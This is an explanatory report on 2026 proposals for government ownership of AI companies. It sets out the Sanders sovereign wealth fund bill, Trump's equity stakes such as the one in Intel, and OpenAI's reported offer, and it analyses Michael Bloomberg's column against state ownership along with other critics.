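# Arguments against government ownership of AI, including Michael Bloomberg's objection

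## What government ownership of AI means and what has been proposed

Government ownership of artificial intelligence means that a state owns all or part of the companies that build AI systems, or the systems themselves. The idea entered mainstream American politics in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced a bill to move half the shares of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and President Donald Trump talked about making the public a partner in the same companies. By July, the press was reporting that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wanted every leading developer to give the government a smaller stake. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg L.P. and a former mayor of New York, replied on 20 July with a column against state ownership and operation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a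 given time and the companies that build them.

People on both sides of the debate use "ownership" for very different arrangements. It can mean that a state takes over a developer, appoints its managers and runs its data centers, or that it holds 5% of the shares, collects dividends and never votes. A decisive objection to a takeover may not apply to a 5% stake.

### The forms of ownership

A share normally gives its owner cash-flow rights, which are a claim on dividends and on the value of the share. It also gives control rights, which include a vote, a part in choosing directors and sometimes a veto. A contract or statute can separate the two, so that a government receives dividends but has no vote, or holds a veto but has no financial claim. Neither right determines who operates the system, meaning whose employees train the model, decide when to release it and run the computers.

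| Form | Cash-flow rights | Control rights | Who operates the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | All | All | The state, or managers it appoints |
| Voting stake | In proportion to the shares | Votes and board seats in proportion to the shares | The company |
| Non-voting stake | In proportion to the shares | None | The company |
| Golden share | Little or none | A veto over named decisions | The company |
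| Sovereign wealth fund | In proportion to the shares the fund holds | Depends on whether the shares vote and on the fund's mandate | The company |
| Model the state builds and runs | None in private companies; the state pays the costs and keeps any revenue | Complete, but only over its own model | The state, or a contractor |

Nationalization is any transfer of a private company to the state that gives the state control, so a large enough voting stake can amount to nationalization. A golden share is at the other end of the scale. The US government has held one in U.S. Steel since 2025, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Deals do not always fit one category. The government's stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel is common stock but came without a board seat.

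A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, like those of Norway and Alaska. The term causes confusion because it doesn't specify what rights the fund's shares carry. Two people can both favor "an AI sovereign wealth fund" while one wants half the votes in every company and the other wants a dividend check. Governments abroad have already used funds to buy into AI. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), describes Chinese state-backed venture funds whose investments often include decision-making rights, and a £500 million British fund, launched in 2026, that backs domestic start-ups to reduce dependence on foreign AI.

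The last row of the table involves no transfer from anyone. A state model offered alongside private ones is usually called a public option.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), is the most detailed proposal and the only one in the form of legislation. It would give the government a voting stake, held in a sovereign wealth fund and large enough to border on nationalization.

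A company pays the tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of its equity. This means issuing as many new shares as already exist, so a company with 100 million shares must issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but their stake in the company is halved.

Sanders previewed this on the Senate floor on 1 June as a "one-time" tax on stock rather than profits, Thomson Reuters reported. The main charge is one-time, but whenever a taxed company later issues shares, including to employees whose options vest, it owes the Treasury an equal number. The public stake would therefore not shrink as the company raised money or paid its staff. If a company underpays, the penalty formula uses 60% instead of 50%.

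The tax would apply above a threshold of $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business, counted across a whole corporate group. "AI business" covers developing or selling any model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, as well as AI data centers, the chips and networking equipment that go into them, and advanced robotics. The tax would therefore cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI.

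Many of the companies concerned also have other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission would have to make each of them split off its AI business within 90 days of enactment, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. The AI company could not conduct or finance any other business, share a director with an outside company, or belong to a parent company that does anything else, so Google could not keep its AI business as a subsidiary.

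A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. Five seats would go to people with specific backgrounds, one each in labor, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own any part of an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

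The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes bipartisan commissioners chosen from names that Congress provides. But under the bill, the Senate majority leader lists the candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three, so the majority party in each chamber controls the names. No more than four commissioners may come from the same party, and the minority's senior members on the relevant committees have a right to be consulted on five of the seats.

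The commission must pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allow, and those directors could put the five goals ahead of profit without any risk of a shareholder suit. It could not use its votes to coordinate rival companies, and it would have to publish its votes every quarter. (The drafting is loose in places: one clause bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from being a commissioner, and a later clause requires reports on what commissioners do on those boards.)

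With half the votes, the commission could block any motion that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. In practice, some shareholders always fail to vote, so the commission would win. Special shares with extra votes would not protect founders' control, because the company must hand over new shares of every class in proportion.

The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for health care, education, housing and the environment. No direct payments can be made until Congress passes an appropriation. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the fund at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 a person.

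Under Sanders's proposal, no payout from the fund may require it to sell stock. Many accounts, including Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), go further and say that the fund could never sell its stock. Sanders told reporters that dividends would fund the payouts, but conceded that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. The proposal also bars the commission from using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, though Congress could still use other money to do so.

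### Trump, Vance and OpenAI

Trump has discussed government stakes in AI companies but has not offered a plan. On 5 June he said that a stake could be "a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would "look into" it, as Beecher Local reported in *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). He also told reporters that he would soon meet the companies about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted the voluntary stakes that Trump was discussing with the compulsory 50% stake in the Sanders bill, and noted that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

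Vice President JD Vance gave a rationale in an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He argued that the industrial revolution made rich people much richer without causing mass joblessness, and that fascism and communism followed in Europe. He rejected cash transfers because they make the poor subservient to the rich. He preferred what the administration calls "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table" before the income is divided. His model was collective bargaining by workers. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* took him to mean that Trump likes the idea of a controlling stake in every American AI company, but nothing it quotes from him goes that far. Vance did not specify whether pre-distribution would mean shares for citizens, shares for workers or more bargaining power over wages.

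In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, cites reports that the company could donate equity to start such a fund. On 2 July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea of each leading AI company giving the government a 5% stake.

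A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has since sought from investors. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, an opinion piece by Hill and Menke for Project Syndicate, puts the total for donated stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. Whether the shares would carry votes, the most important question for control, is still unresolved. The Congressional Research Service noted that as of July nobody had released details of the White House's discussions with the industry.

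### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The Sanders bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. In August, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June as the last action.

In June, Roll Call judged that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to 173 and lead the Senate 56 to 44. This makes a hearing far more likely and would give Democrats control of both lists of commissioners, though Trump would still make the appointments. The bill could still fail, because Democrats lack the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, which is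 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

For now, Sanders has moved on to a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which he plans to bring back in January, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. He is set to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, which does not handle taxes. Other Democrats are talking mostly about rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a coming effort to set guardrails, against a president who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Progressives are still interested in ownership, and Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that they are looking ahead to 2028 and considering how to use government stakes for their own goals.

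Trump's version has better prospects because it has not waited for Congress. He ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. According to the libertarian Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House began buying stakes one deal at a time after realizing that a fund would need legislation. Cato now counts stakes in 41 companies, though more than half of these deals have been announced but not closed. When TIME asked Trump this autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with Anthropic's position had told Reuters in July that the company had held no such talks. After the midterms, CBS News named Nvidia as the possible next addition.

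OpenAI's 5% idea has only been reported, and it would need the agreement of rivals who have not publicly given it. Vance's pre-distribution idea has no legislative text.

### The case for ownership

Supporters make four claims, and they do not all lead to the same row of the table.

The moral case for the Sanders bill rests on where AI came from. Developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that hundreds of millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. Sanders concludes that AI is a public resource, like oil under public land. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, summarizes the argument as "The public built AI — we should own it". Sanders's summary quotes Altman himself as saying that the models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge.

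The premise is hard to dispute for language models but weaker for chips, data centers and robots, which the bill taxes at the same rate. It also doesn't quite justify the bill's payments, which would go to Americans, because the contributors were people all over the world. A defender can fairly answer that a legislature taxes the companies it can reach and pays its own citizens, and that 50% is a political judgment like any other tax rate.

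A supporter can drop the argument about origins and still hold that the public should share the gains. According to Sanders's summary, the eight richest Americans, all of whom it describes as AI oligarchs, together have more than $2.9 trillion, which exceeds the wealth of the bottom 59% of households. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, the income that used to go to wages will go to whoever owns the machines, and broad ownership would be a direct way to keep most people's incomes up. Vance, on the right, has a similar worry. Alaska provides a precedent for sharing gains with the public, having paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth for decades, including $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

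Jacobin also argues that if the AI boom turns out to be a bubble and taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should end up owning it. It thinks taxpayers failed to get ownership in the rescues that followed the 2008 crash.

Sharing the gains requires only cash-flow rights. The Sanders bill cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry supporters of an AI wealth fund, but its quotation from Musk is about federal checks and does not mention a fund. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for income support. These statements do not commit any of them to giving the government half the votes.

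Sanders mainly wants the votes that come with shares. He argues that fewer than a dozen unelected executives now make decisions that will reshape everyone's work and privacy. He told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". He also suggested that the commissioners could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. Shares are attractive in practice because a director learns of a plan before the company carries it out and can oppose it that day, whereas a regulator needs a statute that covers the case. Giving the public this power would require a voting stake, or at least a golden share with well-chosen vetoes.

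Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left with oligarchs. He relies largely on what people in the industry say and propose. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and another, Jacob Coxon, who quit because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He also attacks draft legislation from Anthropic under which, on his reading, regulators could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ackerman allows that the apocalyptic forecasts may be hype to prop up a bubble, but he also holds it against the companies that outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

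If he is right about the danger, a dividend would not address it, and a 5% stake without votes would leave the same people making every decision he objects to. His conclusion also depends on governments handling such a weapon more safely than the companies do.

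## Michael Bloomberg's argument, step by step

In his column of 20 July, Bloomberg predicts that a government with shares in AI companies would make the technology's harms far worse. He argues that the public can get its share of the gains by other means, and that a government shareholder would damage the economy and endanger free speech.

Bloomberg Opinion published the column, and other papers reprinted it. The Korea Herald, which ran the full text, notes that Michael Bloomberg is still the majority owner of the company he founded, the parent of Bloomberg News. The original title was apparently *Government-Owned AI Is a Dangerous Idea*, judging by the link ChinaTechNews gives, but Bloomberg's personal website calls it *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*. Neither title fits a 5% stake very well. Bloomberg doesn't promote AI in general. *AI won't give American children the education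 they need*, an earlier column of his, warned that AI in classrooms could set students back further than phones have.

### The steps

Without the jokes about Karl Marx, the argument runs as follows.

1. The public already benefits from AI. People use chatbots, banks catch fraud, doctors fight disease and farmers raise their yields, and there is more to come.
2. AI will bring new companies, jobs and faster growth. Profits will spread as AI companies list on the stock market, and governments will collect more tax, which can pay for education, job training and a safety net for people who lose work to AI.
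3. If AI companies still pay too little, the remedy is to fix the tax code.
4. So the public doesn't need government ownership in order to share the gains (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. When a government owns shares in private companies, political connections start to matter more than good products, and regulation is corrupted too.
6. The more public money is at stake, the more companies prefer politically safe decisions to risks that could pay off hugely.
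7. The companies become too big and bloated to fail, and the public pays for the bailouts.
8. Large companies already shape rules in their own favor. If their regulator is also a part-owner, they can shut out smaller rivals more easily, so OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake is a "red flag".
9. So government ownership would reduce innovation and consumer choice, push down wages and raise prices (from 5 to 8).
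10. AI companies are often speech platforms. A government that owned part of them could distort what their models tell people, and the danger grows as the models become more capable.
11. So government ownership endangers freedom and democracy (from 10).
12. Both parties should reject it (from 4, 9 and 11).

Bloomberg weighs the benefits of government ownership against its drawbacks, and his argument depends on both. If he were right only about the benefits, ownership would be unnecessary but harmless, and if he were right only about the drawbacks, voters might still decide that the money was worth them.

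### Which steps he supports

Bloomberg gives the most detail on the uses of AI, which few people would dispute. But a farmer gets the same help from a model whoever owns the shares, and the proposals concern who gets the profits. Stock-market listings spread those profits only to people who own stock, directly or through a pension. OpenAI's fund would give every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets", according to a passage Sanders quotes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. His case that government ownership is unnecessary therefore depends mostly on fixing the tax code, and Bloomberg doesn't name a tax or a rate.

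Bloomberg also addresses only the financial reason for ownership. He quotes Trump's claim that a stake would let Americans benefit from AI's success, and replies that they already do. Sanders wants the public to have votes on company boards as well as money, and even a well-designed tax wouldn't provide those votes.

Bloomberg offers little evidence for the economic harms. He first writes that competition "can break down" when a government becomes a shareholder, but within a sentence he drops the qualification and says that cronyism takes root. His one historical example, to which he gives half a sentence, is America's "inefficient defense-industrial base". The example fits poorly because the government has mostly been the weapons makers' customer, not their shareholder. At most, it shows that companies can grow wasteful when they are close to the state, with or without state ownership. He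 calls Washington's existing stakes in technology companies misguided, but he doesn't name any or describe their results.

Bloomberg could have used Intel as an example, as Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations did the same week in a column that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *This is a terrible way to address the risk of A.I* (2026). Around the time the government took its $8.9 billion stake in Intel, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly began pressing technology executives to give the company contracts. Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple now do business with Intel.

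Bloomberg's "red flag" is an inference about OpenAI's motive. A company that offers to give away shares worth tens of billions of dollars probably expects something in return, and protection from smaller rivals is one possibility. OpenAI might also want to win over a hostile public or head off a tax ten times as large as the gift. Bloomberg gives no evidence for one motive over the others. His suspicion also doesn't apply to the Sanders bill, because that tax would be compulsory.

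On speech he offers no example at all, only the observation that free-speech activists are alarmed.

Most of these harms can also happen without government shares. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defended the Sanders plan against earlier critics in June, notes that Trump pressured the broadcaster CBS, in which the government had no stake. Bloomberg concedes that large companies are already too likely to entrench themselves. His argument depends on how much worse government ownership would make these harms, which he never estimates.

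Both sides cite the same event. In June the administration abruptly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users. People's Policy Project takes this as proof that a president can shut down a model without the government owning any of the company. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, take it as a warning and expect ownership to add more political uncertainty. The episode shows that the government already has great power over AI companies, but it doesn't show how much power owning shares would add.

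People's Policy Project also accuses critics of contradicting themselves by portraying the state as a greedy investor when they fear weak regulation and as a clumsy planner when they fear meddling. Bloomberg makes both charges. He writes that "politics trump profits" and that a part-owner would help big companies keep out their rivals, which would increase profits. But the charges are compatible, because a company without serious rivals can afford to please politicians, for instance by keeping a loss-making plant open.

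Bloomberg doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in the column, so he doesn't answer someone who wants public control of AI for that reason. He says that people are still learning AI's downsides, then moves on to ownership. He mentions "the push to regulate" AI in passing, but doesn't say what rules he would accept or who should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Bloomberg doesn't discuss a model that the government builds for itself either. Most of his economic argument is about shareholders, so it wouldn't apply to such a model. His worry about propaganda would still apply, although people could still use private models.

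### Reception and other critics

The column seems to have drawn news reports rather than rebuttals. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (Roytburg, 2026) summarized it for Fortune the next day, and the Swedish site Realtid and the Turkish newspaper Dünya ran similar reports. The closest thing to a reply was *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), published in The Nation on 24 July. It addressed critics in general, arguing that they overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes.

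Free-market think tanks had been attacking the idea since early June, although Roytburg presented Bloomberg as the only person who wasn't cheering, and their arguments fill several gaps in his. At the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that forcing companies to hand over half their stock would likely violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. They also doubt that a donation is voluntary when the recipient controls the donor's contracts and permits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute classes outright ownership as "hard" nationalization and equity stakes as "soft", and rejects both. One of his historical examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter brought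 in to fix the board, decided that the airlines had captured it so completely that only abolishing it would help consumers. But the board regulated the airlines without owning them, so the case counts against heavy regulation at least as much as against ownership. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* opposes the state-built model, predicting that it would be obsolete before it was finished. At the Manhattan Institute, Schrager (2026) objects on investment grounds in *AI might be a great investment*. Tax revenue already rises when AI makes the economy grow, so a fund of AI shares would double the government's bet, and a country with a deficit would be betting borrowed money. The point about borrowing is clearest if the government buys the shares. If it gets them free, it is borrowing only in the sense that it could have sold them to pay down debt.

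None of these think tanks disputes Bloomberg's conclusion, but they differ on what to do instead. Thierer would accept broad-based taxes or general rules, while Huddleston and DeHaven want Congress to limit the government's existing powers too, so that agencies can't use regulation, procurement or export controls to favor particular companies.

### If the stake carries no votes

Bloomberg treats the Sanders bill and OpenAI's offer as versions of one bad idea. Fortune (2026) had called them "very different things" in June, when industry sources were guessing that a donated stake would be between 1% and 5%. Bloomberg doesn't consider whether it matters that the stakes differ in size, or that the Sanders stake would carry voting rights and a donated one might not.

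The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank, opposes an AI wealth fund largely because it would give Trump more power over the industry. CEPR says that a recent Supreme Court decision lets him put anyone he likes in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve, which would undercut the Sanders bill's protections for commissioners. Yet CEPR also proposes that corporations pay their income tax in non-voting shares, at the current rate of 21%. The government would receive the same dividends and buyback terms as other shareholders. A company can shrink its taxable profit on paper, but under this plan it couldn't pay its other shareholders without paying the government too.

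Bloomberg's claim that taxes can achieve the same goal as government ownership (steps 1 to 4) is just as true of non-voting shares, but it is a much weaker objection to them. If the shares are simply a way to collect corporate tax, taking them is one way to fix the tax code.

His warning about favoritism still partly applies. The government couldn't use a board seat to steer the company, but it would still profit when the shares rose and write the rules. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia growing from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. The managers of a fund that held its shares would support its chip sales as zealously as private investors. Lutnick reportedly lobbied for Intel even though the government has no seat on its board.

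The likely amount of favoritism depends on which companies are included. If every corporation handed over the same percentage, as CEPR proposes, the government would have less reason to favor one over another. If only the leading AI developers did, the government would have a financial reason to protect them from start-ups, which is what Bloomberg fears (step 8). Even then, government ownership would differ from an ordinary profits tax only in degree, because the tax also gives the government an interest in large profits.

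The prediction that companies will avoid risk (step 6) is much weaker if the government's shares carry no votes, because managers have less reason to fear a shareholder who can't help to remove them. Bloomberg's reference to taxpayers' money also applies only to shares that the government buys. The government would pay nothing for shares it received through the Sanders tax or a donation, though those shares could still lose their value.

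Bailouts (step 7) depend little on whether the government's shares carry votes. A government with non-voting shares still loses money if the company fails, so it has an extra reason to rescue it. But governments also rescue companies in which they own no shares. The Treasury, for example, became the controlling shareholder of General Motors through the rescue of 2008 and 2009.

The speech argument (step 10) weakens the most if the government's shares carry no votes, because a shareholder without votes has no formal say over how a company trains its models or what they may tell users. An administration could still threaten a company's contracts or export licenses, but it can do that today. A golden share would strengthen the argument because it carries a veto. The Trump administration has used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois,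 and Thierer fears similar pressure on AI companies over content.

If the government's shares carried no votes, Bloomberg's objection would mainly be that the government would profit from the success of companies it regulates. CEPR sees "no obvious downside" in its own plan, but non-voting shares would still give the government that financial interest.

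## A regulator that owns shares in the companies it regulates

In an interview with CBS News, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Officials might hold back a rule that the whole industry should face, or favor the companies in which the government owns shares over their competitors. Favoritism is the more serious danger when the government's stake is small.

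### What a rule would cost the government

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and a regulator wants to make it test each new model for several months before release. Investors expect the delay to cut the company's value by 5%, or $50 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $2.5 billion, and one with 50% would lose $25 billion. An antitrust case or a limit on exports would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

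The loss might not deter anyone, because the regulator's staff don't receive the dividends and a rule that prevents a serious accident could save the public far more than $2.5 billion. Private shareholders can ignore most of the harm a company does to outsiders, but a government can't, so a government that weighed everything correctly would still want the rule.

But the loss would show up in the share price at once, while the accident might never happen. Politicians also take credit for rising share prices. Trump took a "victory lap" in June over Intel's stock, which had risen more than sixfold in the ten months since the government's intervention, according to *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026). An agency head who then proposed a rule that hurt Intel would be undermining a success the president had claimed.

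### The comparison with corporate tax

Defenders of ownership can reply that the 21% corporate tax already gives the government an interest in profits, and a larger one than a 5% stake would. If a company pays the full rate, its shareholders keep 79 cents of every dollar of profit. A company worth $1 trillion to its shareholders will therefore pay the government taxes worth about $266 billion today. A rule that cut its profits by 5% would cost about $13.3 billion in tax, more than five times the loss on a 5% stake. Adding the stake would increase the government's total loss by only about a fifth, though adding a 50% stake would nearly triple it. (Many companies pay less than the full rate, and a developer without profits pays nothing yet, so the real tax interest is smaller.)

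The comparison with tax fails when business moves from one company to another. Suppose a government contract shifts $50 billion of value from company A to a rival that pays the same tax rate.

| Event | Tax revenue | 5% stake in A | 50% stake in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule cuts A's value by $50 billion | Falls by $13.3 billion | Falls by $2.5 billion | Falls by $25 billion |
| $50 billion of value moves from A to a rival | Hardly changes | Falls by $2.5 billion | Falls by $25 billion |

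Unlike corporate tax, a stake in one company gives the government a reason to care which company wins. An equal stake in every competitor would remove that reason but create other problems.

A government stake can also distort competition even if regulators treat every company fairly. Lincicome argues that when the government invests in one company, lenders and investors see its rivals as riskier and charge them more for capital. A start-up competing with an OpenAI partly owned by the government might have to pay more to raise money.

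### The Intel stake

The administration's largest holding, a stake in Intel, gives it very little control over the company. Under terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. It paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a program to supply the military with secure chips.

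The deal also includes a less passive term, a five-year warrant that lets the government buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. The government can use it only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for customers, falls below 51%. Intel's shares now trade far above $20, so if the company sold that much of the business, the government could buy shares at a steep discount, which would cost the other shareholders heavily.

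Price and Liedtke (2025) reported in *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain* that the government's Intel stake had a paper gain of $1.9 billion when Trump announced it. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Mint reported that it later reached $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion in a selloff.

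Lincicome thinks Intel's investors are partly paying for Washington's favor. He cites a Cato estimate that Intel's market value would be $268 billion lower if its shares had merely kept pace with the chip industry, though he attributes some of that difference to the chief executive's turnaround plan. The government's share of the difference is about $27 billion. If he is even partly right, the government would lose money by starting to treat Intel like any other company.

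### The rest of the portfolio

Cato's count was 12 companies in February 2026, when Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, described "permanent and direct equity stakes". It was 31 deals in August and is now 41 companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 48 deals worth $30.3 billion (Hillman, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*).

Cato's latest figure is for companies, while the Council counts deals and includes "quasi-equity", such as warrants that the government may never use. The Council also includes six deals by the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank. Cato probably leaves these out, since its August count covered only three agencies and the Council lists four. Without the development bank, the Council's total would be at most 42 deals, compared with Cato's 41 companies.

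Estimates of the cost vary mainly because they were made at different times. A figure of about $10 billion that still circulates comes from CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, published in February. The Council's $30.3 billion is the value of announced investments, not the amount the government has spent.

Most of the companies make chips, mine or process minerals, or build quantum computers. When Mint had counted 43 deals, 14 were in chips, at least 16 in materials and nine in quantum computing, including a $1 billion commitment to IBM.

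### The legal authority

In 2018, Congress authorized the development bank to buy minority stakes. For most of the other deals, the administration has relied on laws that don't mention government shareholding. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* examines these laws in detail.

The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department give companies "financial assistance" and make contracts on terms it considers appropriate. The act neither permits nor forbids taking shares in return. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required the department to take equity or warrants from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted it.

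The administration appears to have used the Defense Production Act to take its stake in MP Materials, a rare-earths producer. Part of that act lets the president support critical industries "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The administration got its golden share in U.S. Steel during a national-security review of a Japanese takeover. The president can block such takeovers, so the government can ask for almost anything in return for approving one.

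The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 could limit larger stakes. It allows an agency to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if another law specifically authorizes the purchase. The government would argue that Intel, in which it owns less than 10%, isn't acting as an agency. It would have more trouble defending a controlling stake in an AI developer acquired without legislation.

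As a practical matter, Lawfare argues, a company that agrees to a stake is unlikely to sue over it, which would also apply to OpenAI's reported offer. But other shareholders may object. An Intel shareholder has sued in Delaware, alleging that the directors handed over about $11 billion in stock for "no meaningful consideration", according to Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake*. The suit seeks to void the deal.

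### Whether a stake has changed an official decision

The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department removed all the milestones Intel hadn't yet met on its six subsidized projects in August 2025 "in exchange for the equity stake". The department now treats the projects as complete because Intel has spent enough money on them, and it no longer asks for progress reports on the old milestones. Intel says the deal also ended the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits.

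The government gave up a great deal for its shares. Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio factory and, according to Lawfare, may have been unable to keep its commitments. If so, the government could have tried to recover the money. The department also renegotiated awards with 13 other companies, but GAO calls Intel's terms unique.

This trade shows that officials were willing to give up their power to enforce an agreement in order to get shares. It concerned the conditions of a subsidy and took place when the government acquired the shares, so it doesn't show that a regulator later went easy on a company because the government owned part of it. GAO also found that when the department set the size of later awards, it considered for the first time how much equity companies would provide.

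Lincicome's examples of favoritism vary in strength. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to seek a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. If the reports are accurate, officials used a trade decision to find Intel a customer. But the government bought its Intel shares in the same month as Cook's visit, so the pressure may have started before it owned any.

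L3Harris, a defense company, won two large contracts for missile propulsion three months after the Pentagon invested $1 billion in its rocket-motor business. The timing is weak evidence of favoritism, because a government that wants more missiles has good reason both to invest in the company and to order from it.

The government deliberately favored MP Materials by taking a stake in the company and guaranteeing a price for its minerals well above the market rate. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, writes that the departments buying stakes promised to use state power to make their investments more valuable. The argument for doing this in minerals is serious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* warns that China can tighten supply once competing producers have disappeared, and an American producer may need protection to survive. Similar help for OpenAI or Nvidia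 would hurt their American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

Lincicome's list contains no safety rule, antitrust case or export license that came out differently because of a stake. The portfolio is a weak test of that part of the argument, because most of it is in companies the government is trying to build up. The government wants more magnets and more American chips, so it has little reason to restrain the companies that make them.

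### Nvidia

Nvidia would be a harder test, because the government decides where it can sell its best AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November over a relationship with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang later told Congress he did not believe she was an intelligence asset, according to Hindustan Times. Officials were also investigating whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company she used to run, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

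The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump had reportedly dialed into a board meeting to argue for him, and the White House said the president was "totally involved", according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Nvidia said it had relied on input from senior officials in concluding that Huang posed no national security risk. Its shares rose more than 30% that day.

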